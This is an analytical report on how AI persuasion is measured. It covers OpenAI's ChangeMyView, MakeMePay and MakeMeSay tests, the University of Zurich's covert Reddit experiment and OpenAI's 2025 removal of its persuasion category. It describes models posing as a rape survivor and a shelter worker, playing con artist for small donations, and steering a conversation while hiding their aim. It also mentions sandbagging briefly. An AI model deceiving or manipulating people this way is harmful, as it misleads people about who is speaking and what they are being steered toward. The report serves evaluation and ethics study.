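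OpenAI never meant the percentile to settle the rating alone. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) calls such tests "indicators". When a model reaches an indicator's threshold or seems close to it, an internal Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further and decides on the rating. An indicator only has to prompt this review early enough. A low score is some reassurance, because a model that argued worse than most forum members would be unlikely to rival a national campaigner through the quality of its words.

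A score in the 80s is much less reassuring, because a model might sway an election even if some people write better than it does. It could send each voter a competent message about that voter's own worries, and send another the following week. OpenAI makes a similar point in the deep research card, writing that real-world persuasion risk depends not only on the ability to generate persuasive content but also on how people personalise it, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. In the same passage, OpenAI announced that it was reconsidering its approach. Two months later it said it would stop assessing models for persuasion risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

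OpenAI called the thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but found it very vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high across the framework. That last criticism seems fair for persuasion, since a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would be extremely dangerous to test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have considered the upper levels plausible. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as expecting "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

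### Argumentative reasoning, hazard and headline

OpenAI's system cards list the capability behind each persuasion test. For ChangeMyView it is "argumentative reasoning", a skill that schools teach. The tests listed alongside it, including the con-artist game MakeMePay, are labelled with terms such as "manipulation" and "social engineering". All of them count towards the same persuasion rating, which was Medium for o1.

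The modest label describes the test better than its place among the hazards does. The raters read one-off rebuttals on everyday subjects, and many people have good reasons to ask for help writing them. OpenAI's safety training also supports this view. The company reports that the finished version of o1 refused to write political messages for another of the tests, but that deep research does not refuse the ChangeMyView task. A low percentile on that task would therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than an unwillingness to argue.

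The word "reasoning" may still be too strong. Although a high percentile is good evidence that people found the replies convincing, it is only weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. OpenAI hasn't published the rubric and doesn't report that anyone checked the replies for accuracy. A rater scoring replies about tax or diet could easily reward an invented figure, as Anthropic's readers apparently did.

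The press mostly reported the score as a contest between machines and people. Ars Technica's headline refers to "82 percent of Reddit users", although the score compares the models' arguments with replies from a single forum. It also suggests that the models had persuaded somebody. The article itself is more careful, calling the models' writing "human-level" and explaining OpenAI's worry that cheap arguments of that quality could feed astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. TechCrunch's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* presents the test as newly revealed in the o3-mini card, although OpenAI had described it in detail the previous September.

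OpenAI errs in the opposite direction in its own summary, by understating the result. It describes o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive to human-written text", yet by its own measure raters put them ahead of a random human reply 80% to 90% of the time. That is within the human range but well above the typical reply. "Human-level" matches the framework's definition of Medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release the model, while "more persuasive than 82 percent" makes a better headline.

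## The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with members of ChangeMyView on the forum. The members didn't know that software was writing to them or that they were part of an experiment. OpenAI had asked outside raters to score replies to old posts, whereas the Zurich team could see whether the people who held the opinions said they had changed their minds.

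The researchers never made their names public or published a full paper. The main source on their method is *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an interim summary they shared with the forum's moderators and later withdrew.

### How the accounts worked

A model first filtered out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. A program then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

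- *Generic*: the models saw only the post.
- *Personalised*: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned*: the writer was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.

For the first two conditions, the researchers used a mix of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge picked one in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

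The summary doesn't mention that the models invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. After the experiment came to light, the moderators released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person. A language model labelled the comments, so the figure is approximate.

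### What the posters acknowledged

The researchers reported the share of comments that earned a delta. They also ranked each condition's rate among the rates of individual forum members. The "experts" in the table are members who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

| Writer | Delta rate | 95% interval | Percentile among members | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
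| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

Unlike OpenAI's ratings, these deltas came from the people whose opinions were being challenged. The posters didn't know that researchers were watching, so they had no reason to give the answer a researcher might want. But some deltas mark only a partial change. In a discussion reproduced in the summary, the poster wants higher pay for teachers of subjects that are hard to staff, such as physics. Someone asks why every teacher's pay shouldn't be raised, and the poster agrees and awards a delta. The poster still seems to want higher pay for physics teachers, but now wants it for all other teachers too.

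Raters' preferences are a poor guide to how often model-written arguments change posters' views. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared model-written arguments with human comments that had won deltas, meaning that they had changed the poster's view. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers judged the model's argument more likely to do so, but nobody had tried the models' arguments on the posters. When the Zurich team did try model-written arguments on posters, more than 80% of the arguments earned no delta, even in the best condition.

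### Was the comparison with people fair?

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three model conditions but not to a human one. The human figure comes from whatever comments forum members wrote, so the comparison between models and people is weaker than the comparisons among the models.

The counting rule for the baseline favours people. The baseline covers only direct replies to the post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the poster's view, and a reply counts as successful if a delta appears anywhere in the discussion beneath it. In the teachers' pay discussion, the opening reply accuses the poster of "free market neoliberal thinking" and fails to persuade them, but it counts as a success because the later suggestion to raise everyone's pay earned a delta. The archive has 1,532 comments by the models' accounts in 1,515 discussions, so the accounts seldom came back to argue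 further and had fewer chances to succeed after a failed first reply.

Other features of the design favour the models. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, objects that the researchers did not control for truth or effort. Forum members often reply quickly, whereas the models wrote 16 drafts every time, and half of the comments in the archive are between 200 and 256 words long. When Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similar opening replies on the forum in their 2016 study, length alone predicted which reply won a delta about 60% of the time.

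The models also replied quickly, and in Tan and colleagues' data early replies had an advantage even among first-time commenters. The first two replies succeeded three times as often as the tenth. Tripling the human rate would give about 8%, close to the community-aligned model's rate but less than half the rate of either of the other two. The Zurich researchers say their results hold when they control for the time between post and comment, but the summary gives no figures for this.

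The choice of discussions is harder to assess. The filter removed posts about recent events, where people may be more or less stubborn than usual, and the researchers don't say whether they removed the same posts from the human baseline. They also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded every post that later disappeared. Munger argues that this could explain the entire effect if the comments on the surviving posts were more persuasive than the discarded ones.

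A rough calculation suggests that discarding posts does not explain the models' overall advantage over humans. If the three groups were of equal size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the discarded posts would have added any, the models' overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. But the community-aligned model's rate would fall to about 4%, too close to the human baseline to count as a clear win.

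The percentiles compare the models with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. They therefore support a claim about beating most users better than OpenAI's percentile did, which compared single replies. Munger goes too far in calling the 99th percentile "completely meaningless" because of the differences in truth and effort. The rank doesn't isolate the models' skill at arguing, but it does describe how often the accounts succeeded. The researchers overstated the result when they wrote that it was approaching thresholds associated with existential risk from AI. They cite a scale for ranking general intelligence, and success on one debating forum is weak evidence of general intelligence.

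### Good arguments, false stories and tailoring

Before language models took part in ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues had found that replies that won a delta tended to use new wording and link to evidence. These replies also tended to have more paragraphs, more examples and more hedges, such as "it could be the case". They shared more of the post's small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of". A line of argument succeeded more often when one person pursued it alone than when several joined in.

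Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments referred to outside sources, such as laws or research reports. Although 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster, 73% also conceded something or expressed some agreement. These features suited the models, which might therefore have beaten the average member without invented identities. But these features may not have won the deltas, and a false personal story could also be very effective. If a poster doubts that men suffer lasting harm from sexual abuse, a supposed survivor's account is evidence that other members can't easily match or challenge.

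The Zurich experiment can't show how many deltas were due to the false stories, because the researchers did not vary whether the models used them. They could have told the models to avoid personal claims in a random half of the discussions and compared the delta rates. The archive can't show this either, because it doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment.

Tailoring comments to the poster was the only element the researchers tested separately. Personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Profiling the posters was among the most criticised parts of the study, but the experiment provides no good evidence that it helped. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

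### The defence and the objections

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study. They noted that people come to ChangeMyView to ask for arguments against their own views, and said a team member had checked every comment for harm. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports their argument that a realistic test required posters who were unaware of the experiment, because someone running a real influence campaign would not identify themselves.

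People who know that a machine is writing may respond differently, so realism is some reason to conceal who wrote the comments, but it does not justify posing as a rape survivor. The manual checks were also a weak safeguard. Under the team's plan, which Munger quotes, the checker would delete comments that were ethically problematic or that mentioned being AI-generated. The checks therefore helped keep the experiment secret, and they did not stop the false survivor's story from being posted. The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had consented, and told it "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

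The moderators told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. They objected that this team hadn't asked, and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

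Some critics worried less about individual posters than about the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also counts the marginalised people whom the accounts impersonated among those harmed.

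Research ethics allows exceptions to consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions: the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and participants learn of the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher working in a school needs the school's. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, though she admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. It is debatable whether another method could have answered the question. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people, but participants in those experiments know they are being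 studied.

### What the university and Reddit did

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and in its summary the team says only that the committee approved the study.

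The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the project had produced important insights and the risks were minimal. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities before any experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) cites the case as a sign that research ethics committees can't oversee such work alone, because the work also involves platform rules, contracts,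 privacy law and new AI legislation.

The researchers had written that no user ever voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

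### One delta rate, two uses

The Zurich researchers treated the delta rates as a measure of both writing quality and manipulation risk within a single page. They ranked the models against the forum's best debaters and described them as surpassing every known benchmark of human persuasiveness. Then they warned that the same ability could serve election interference, and called on platforms to detect AI-generated manipulation. The moderators considered the deltas themselves part of the harm. By the rough count above, about 70 people had publicly credited a nonexistent person with changing their view.

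The experiment is better evidence of manipulation risk than of writing quality. The 18% would be proof of good writing only if the arguments did the persuading, and the false stories, the speed and the 16 drafts make that hard to show. A propagandist would use all of these together, so the combined effect is what matters for judging the risk of a covert campaign. Even for that purpose, the evidence is limited, because ChangeMyView's posters have asked people to change their minds, which most targets of a campaign haven't, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

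The ethical objection doesn't depend on how often the comments won deltas, because the account that posed as a rape survivor would have deceived just as many readers if it had never won one.

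## GPT-4.5, released as a better writer and rated a medium persuasion risk

On 27 February 2025, while the Zurich team was still using its accounts to argue with people on Reddit, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI recommended the model for writing and conversation in the launch post, and rated it a medium risk for persuasion in the system card published the same day. The tests behind the two documents have little in common.

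### What OpenAI claimed about the writing

In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI credits the model with stronger "aesthetic intuition and creativity" and more "EQ", or emotional intelligence. It recommends the model for uses including writing help, coaching and brainstorming. In one example, a user is upset about failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user would like to talk or prefers a distraction, while the reply shown for comparison is a six-point list of advice. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman called GPT-4.5 the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person".

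OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) opens with much of the same praise. On the card's web page, the scorecard entry "Persuasion: Medium" comes just before the paragraph that recommends the model for writing. The card's chapter on dangerous capabilities also mentions "improved writing ability", but OpenAI doesn't connect it with the persuasion results that follow.

### What the testers preferred

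OpenAI's launch post gives evidence from human judges who compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answer on 56.8% of creative requests, 63.2% of professional ones and 57.0% of everyday ones, according to the categories in DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*.

A tester may prefer an answer because it reads well, but also because it is correct, short or kind. In one test of general knowledge, GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37% of the questions, against 62% for GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4.5's wins, especially on professional requests, may therefore have had little to do with its prose. The win rate for creative requests comes closest to measuring writing quality, and it is the lowest of the three. None of the three measures whether an answer changed a tester's mind.

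A win rate of 56.8% could mean that GPT-4.5 was slightly better on nearly every creative request. It could also mean that testers saw no real difference on 86 requests out of 100 and picked at random, but clearly preferred GPT-4.5 on the other 14, giving it about 43 + 14 = 57 wins. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, called the win rates "not actually that high" and wanted to see results with an extra button for "about the same", which would have separated these cases. He also quotes Nathan Labenz, who was more favourable and pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. By that standard 63% is a solid improvement, though 57% is only 7 points above an even split, while 70% is 20 points above.

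Other readers were less impressed with the writing. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, posted answers by GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and let the public vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Five prompts are too few to refute OpenAI's figure. If GPT-4o's answer is the favourite on 43% of creative prompts, it will still win at least four rounds in five about 11% of the time.

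The poll started an argument about who should judge. The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that ranking models by writing quality requires people who recognise good writing, and that many don't. Mowshowitz complained that people have no taste, then admitted that he had sided with the public on all but one of the samples. He also asked a Claude model, whose choices looked random. A preference win rate avoids this argument by counting every tester's choice equally. That is reasonable for a company that wants to please its customers, but it means the win rate measures popularity, which only partly reflects quality.

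### MakeMePay: many small donations

OpenAI reported four persuasion tests in the o1 card, two of them with human judges. For GPT-4.5 it reported only MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which are games between models. It doesn't explain why it left out ChangeMyView, which it had included in the deep research card two days earlier. The GPT-4.5 card therefore contains no human judgement of the model's persuasive writing, even though OpenAI advertised the model as a writer.

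In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from GPT-4o, which OpenAI tells to be rational about how to use its $100. After 1,000 conversations, OpenAI counts how many ended in a payment and calculates what share of the available $100,000 the con artist received.

GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model. OpenAI's staff read the conversations and found that it asked for very little: "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." Deep research succeeded less often but took more money in total. The table combines these results with figures from the o1 and deep research system cards.

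| Model | Conversations with a payment | Share of all money | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 27% | 4% | about $15 |
| Deep research | 36% | 21% | about $58 |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | below 21% | below $37 |

Deep research collected about $21,000 from some 360 payments, an average of about $58. GPT-4.5 collected less in total from 570 payments, so its average must have been under $37. If every payment had been $3, its total would have been $1,710.

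Whether GPT-4.5 or deep research is the better con artist depends on whether success is measured by how often the model gets paid or by how much money it gets. A scammer who wants the most money would choose deep research. GPT-4.5's results would matter more to a fraudster who wants a list of people willing to pay once, and also to an honest charity, since fundraisers commonly ask for small amounts. Asking for a small amount requires no deception. These conversations are manipulative because the model plays a con artist and because of whatever story it told to explain why it needed the money, and neither percentage shows how much that story contributed.

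The size of the request could account for much of GPT-4.5's success, regardless of how well it writes. OpenAI could test this by telling every model to ask for exactly $3. It is also unclear how closely people's donations would match GPT-4o's. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be helpful, and it gives up nothing by donating imaginary money, while a person with $100 has other uses for it.

Schmalbach, a software developer, gives GPT-4o's score as con artist as 1%. Some of the rise from 1% to 57% may reflect a difference in willingness rather than ability. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported that safety training had significantly reduced the donations won by two of its earlier models.

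Schmalbach also calls the small requests "particularly insidious" because they avoided suspicion. But in the card, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o paid and does not report that larger requests had made it suspicious. Windows Central's *Sam Altman on GPT-4.5* describes the model as good at getting money from "other AI models", although OpenAI tested it only on GPT-4o.

### MakeMeSay: steering a conversation

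In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", without revealing what it is trying to do. The tested model is not allowed to say the word first. OpenAI plays 32 games for each codeword and reports the share that the tested model wins.

GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. The previous best was 62%, by the small reasoning model o3-mini. Deep research won 24%, less than GPT-4o did when it played against itself.

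Someone trying to get a friend to say "crate" might ask about moving house and how to pack the books. The messages wouldn't need to be eloquent or argue for anything, but the player has to keep the conversation natural and hide its purpose. Winning is a form of deception, but doesn't require changing the other player's opinion. Of the two games, this one is further from what readers would recognise as persuasive writing.

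In the o1 card, OpenAI had written that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success on this task". The February results don't fit that claim well. GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, yet it beat the earlier record in this game by ten points. Deep research, which led many of those tests, did worse at the game than the much weaker GPT-4o.

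The two games also rank the models differently. Deep research took the most money of any model but was among the worst at the word game. If persuasiveness were a single quantity, the same models should do well at both games. Because the rankings differ, an average of the two scores would be hard to interpret.

### The political messages that people compared

One of the tests missing from the GPT-4.5 card would have come closer to linking writing with persuasion. For the o1 card, OpenAI had models write short political messages for social media. People saw two messages by different models and chose the more persuasive one, as if they were reading both online. Both messages answered the same prompt and supported the same side, so readers' own politics were less likely to decide their choice. The prompts asked for various styles, including sarcasm, disparagement and careful logic.

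This test has almost the same format as the GPT-4.5 launch test, in which readers choose between two texts and the results are reported as a win rate. Only the question differs. A reader might prefer the wittier of two messages but think the plainer one is more likely to win votes. Neither test measured whether readers' political views changed.

The version of GPT-4o then in use beat o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, though o1 came close, with a win rate of 47.1% against it. This was a version of o1 without the usual safety training, used because the finished one refused to write the messages. OpenAI had built o1 for hard problems in mathematics and science, but this gave it no advantage in short political writing.

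OpenAI notes in the same card that this GPT-4o "takes into account more user preference data", and gives this as one reason why results may differ from those in its earlier o1-preview card. The test can't show that training a model to please users also makes it more persuasive, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. A fair test would compare two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the preference data.

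GPT-4.5 might well have refused the task, as o1 did. OpenAI lists "safety training for political persuasion tasks" among the model's protections, along with monitoring and investigations of suspected influence operations. OpenAI doesn't report how well that training works on its own. On a set of deliberately difficult requests covering political persuasion, extremism, self-harm and illicit advice, GPT-4.5 avoided an unsafe answer 51% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1.

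### Did better writing make it more persuasive?

The documents show that people liked GPT-4.5's answers somewhat more than GPT-4o's, and that GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's other models at getting GPT-4o to donate money and say codewords, but they don't show that the first result explains the second.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in almost everything OpenAI measured. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose from 9% to 37%, and its score on difficult science questions rose from 54% to 71%. Any two abilities that improved will appear related when only two models are compared, so this comparison would equally link better mathematics to success at getting donations. To find out whether writing and persuasion are related, OpenAI would have to measure both in many models, but the launch post gives preference figures only for this pair.

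The sizes of the changes don't match well either. If Schmalbach's figure for GPT-4o is right, the payment rate rose from 1% to 57%, while testers preferred GPT-4.5's creative answers only 57% of the time. Such a small advantage in general appeal probably doesn't explain such a large change in the game. The small requests and a difference in how readily the two models play a con artist are more likely explanations.

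Deep research makes the link look weaker still. It did well on ChangeMyView but lost three quarters of its word games.

A connection between writing quality and persuasion is still plausible, especially in conversation. OpenAI's internal testers described GPT-4.5 as "warm, intuitive, and natural", and a natural manner would help in a game where the persuadee must not notice that the other player is steering it. A researcher could test this by having GPT-4.5 decide what to ask for and when, while GPT-4o writes the messages, and then swapping their roles. If success depended mostly on which model did the planning, the wording would matter little.

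Journalists had both sets of results from the first day. Windows Central put the claims about EQ and writing near its account of MakeMePay. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* treats all the scores as achievements. It covers the model's ranking on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between answers, including answers to creative writing requests. It also includes a result that a safety team would read as a warning, the model's first place in the Elimination Game, a tournament that tests "social reasoning, strategy, and deception".

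### A medium rating, and tests under revision

OpenAI called GPT-4.5's persuasion results "state-of-the-art" and rated the model Medium for persuasion risk, the same as o1. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. Mowshowitz agreed, seeing "noticeable steps up in persuasion, but nothing too worrisome".

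The Medium rating is believable, but the two games do little to support it. A win over GPT-4o can't show how a model compares with human persuaders, so a perfect score in both games would have been weak evidence for High, and a score of 57% or 72% is weak evidence that the model is below High. The ChangeMyView test, which used human judges, had been better evidence for Medium, but OpenAI reported no such result for GPT-4.5.

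OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its tests were incomplete. It repeated, almost word for word, the deep research card's statement that it was reconsidering how to assess real-world persuasion, where personalisation, distribution and repetition also matter. It changed "persuasive content" to "persuasive writing". In both cards, OpenAI treats good persuasive text as only one part of the risk.

OpenAI had argued that deep research was too slow and costly for mass persuasion. It didn't repeat the argument for GPT-4.5, although Willison lists the model at $150 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. A million 200-word messages would cost about $40,000 with GPT-4.5 and under $3,000 with GPT-4o. A propagandist on a tight budget would choose the older model, but $40,000 is far less than human writers would cost for the same number of messages. The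 high price made GPT-4.5's future uncertain from the start, and OpenAI's documentation now lists it as *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*.

The launch post may be more relevant than the games to the emotional reliance that OpenAI had seen in real influence operations. A warm manner and a sense of when to listen might lead someone to rely on a model. Mowshowitz collected comments from enthusiastic early users. One described a single conversation that had lasted two days, and another called GPT-4.5 "probably the most addictive" model he had tried. These are only a few remarks by people who like new models. But MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are single conversations between programs, so they can't show whether a person would come to depend on GPT-4.5, or what it could persuade that person to do after a month.

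## OpenAI's decision in 2025 to stop tracking persuasion

On 15 April 2025, about seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI replaced the safety framework it had used to rate that model a medium persuasion risk. The new framework has no persuasion rating. OpenAI no longer commits to testing a model's persuasiveness before release, or to publishing a result.

### What changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists persuasion as neither a "tracked category" nor a "research category". Tracked categories are capabilities that OpenAI measures for each major release and prepares safeguards against. There are now three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI created the research categories for capabilities that don't qualify for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promises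 to study how that harm might come about, develop better tests and share summaries with the public where feasible. The five research categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work under the framework, and kept only High and Critical. The old framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it was rated Medium or below, so none of its released models had a High rating for persuasion. Keeping the persuasion category would therefore not have blocked any of those releases, and the immediate effect of removing it was to end the required testing and reporting.

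In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assigned persuasion to three other parts of its safety work:

- the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which OpenAI cites as prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations

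The Model Spec affects what a model is willing to do, while the restrictions and investigations deal with what customers do. None of them measures what a model is able to do. OpenAI measures that for tracked categories by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

### The criteria for tracking

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
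- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: there is a plausible scenario in which the harm would be severe.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome without advanced AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. An outcome also counts as new if only the scale, the cost or the kind of person responsible is new.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

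OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but doesn't say which criterion they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so the main reason may be that these risks don't meet that definition.

### The case for handling persuasion elsewhere

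There is a good argument that testing before release is the wrong way to control this risk. The personalisation, distribution and repetition that OpenAI's system cards had mentioned mostly happen after release, when an investigator can see a group of accounts spreading the same story. Investigators can often tell little from the text alone, since a scammer and a charity may ask for much the same letter. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision, saying that persuasion risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than the risk of help with weapons or cyberattacks.

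It is also unclear what OpenAI would do about a high persuasion score. OpenAI can train a model to refuse certain questions about making pathogens, and most customers will never notice. But a model that refused to write persuasively would be of little use for a job application, a sermon or a fundraising appeal. OpenAI would probably rely on the usage rules and monitoring it already has.

OpenAI argues that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". A propagandist turned away by one developer can use another's model, while social media platforms control the accounts and legislators write the election rules. OpenAI points to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets a standard for recording where images and other media come from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI (2026) still lists deepfakes and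 content provenance among its policy priorities.

Provenance records can help viewers recognise a fake video, but they help much less with persuasive text. The University of Zurich's accounts posted plain text on ChangeMyView, which normally loses any record of its origin when copied and pasted. Someone talking to ChatGPT already knows that a machine is answering, so a label would add nothing, even if the conversation were manipulative.

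Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or handle it through its existing guidelines. He was describing the shift more than objecting to it, and said its effect on politics remained to be seen. However, regulators and platforms need to know how persuasive a model is before they can decide what to do about it. Outside researchers can test this once the model is public, but before then only the developer and those it gives access can do so.

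Zvi Mowshowitz objects more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought the persuasion category was one of the best features of the 2023 framework, and he considers dropping it altogether a mistake. He agrees that much of the problem needs a response from society, but says this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The old Critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he doubts that society could cope with such a model even if people knew it was coming.

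OpenAI could reply that no model is known to be anywhere near that level. Mowshowitz answers that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories when it learns significant new information. But if it doesn't regularly test for persuasion, that information is more likely to come from harm that has already happened.

### How persuasion fares against each criterion

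The plausibility criterion is easy to meet, because OpenAI needs only to identify a path to severe harm. For example, someone could use a model during an epidemic to persuade people to refuse a vaccine. OpenAI itself described another path in 2023, when it warned that extremely persuasive models could become weapons for controlling states.

OpenAI's case is much stronger on measurability. None of its published tests closely tracked the potential for mass deaths or enormous losses. In the ChangeMyView test, raters scored replies about everyday disagreements, and in MakeMePay, GPT-4o gave away imaginary money. Experiments that measure attitude change in people would be better, but they take time, and OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. Even a good experiment would show only how far people's opinions moved, and researchers would still have to guess the effects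 of using the model on a whole country.

Yet the difficulty of measuring persuasion is a reason to make it a research category. OpenAI created those categories partly for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. It included nuclear and radiological risks among them even though it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Persuasion is easier to study, since researchers can recruit a few thousand volunteers and ask about their views.

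Whether persuasion can cause severe harm depends largely on the kind of harm. Under OpenAI's definition, swinging an election counts only if it leads to deaths or losses on the required scale. In the 2023 framework, by contrast, the power to affect elections dramatically was part of the reasoning behind the High level. Ordinary fraud also falls short unless it is extremely widespread. At $1,000 per victim, scammers would have to cheat 200 million people to take $200 billion.

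The vaccine example could meet the threshold. If a campaign persuaded a million people to refuse a vaccine that would have lowered each person's risk of dying by half a percentage point, about 5,000 more people would die. Persuasion on that scale is doubtful, because nobody has shown that a model can change a million people's behaviour on a matter of life and death. But the criterion requires only a plausible scenario, so reasonable people could disagree about whether persuasion meets it.

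Persuasion can count as new under OpenAI's test, even though governments and swindlers practised it long before 2021, because the test also covers outcomes that AI makes possible on a new scale, at a new cost or for a new kind of person. If a human writer needs ten minutes for each personal message, a million messages take about 83 years of full-time work. A government could pay for that, but a lone extremist could not. GPT-4o could write the same number of messages for a few thousand dollars.

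OpenAI applies this reasoning to biology. A model can reach the High level there by helping people with only basic technical training make biological weapons that experts already know how to make. Persuasion could qualify in the same way, by giving more people an existing ability. But producing text is only part of an influence campaign, and a lone extremist would still have to get a million people to read the messages.

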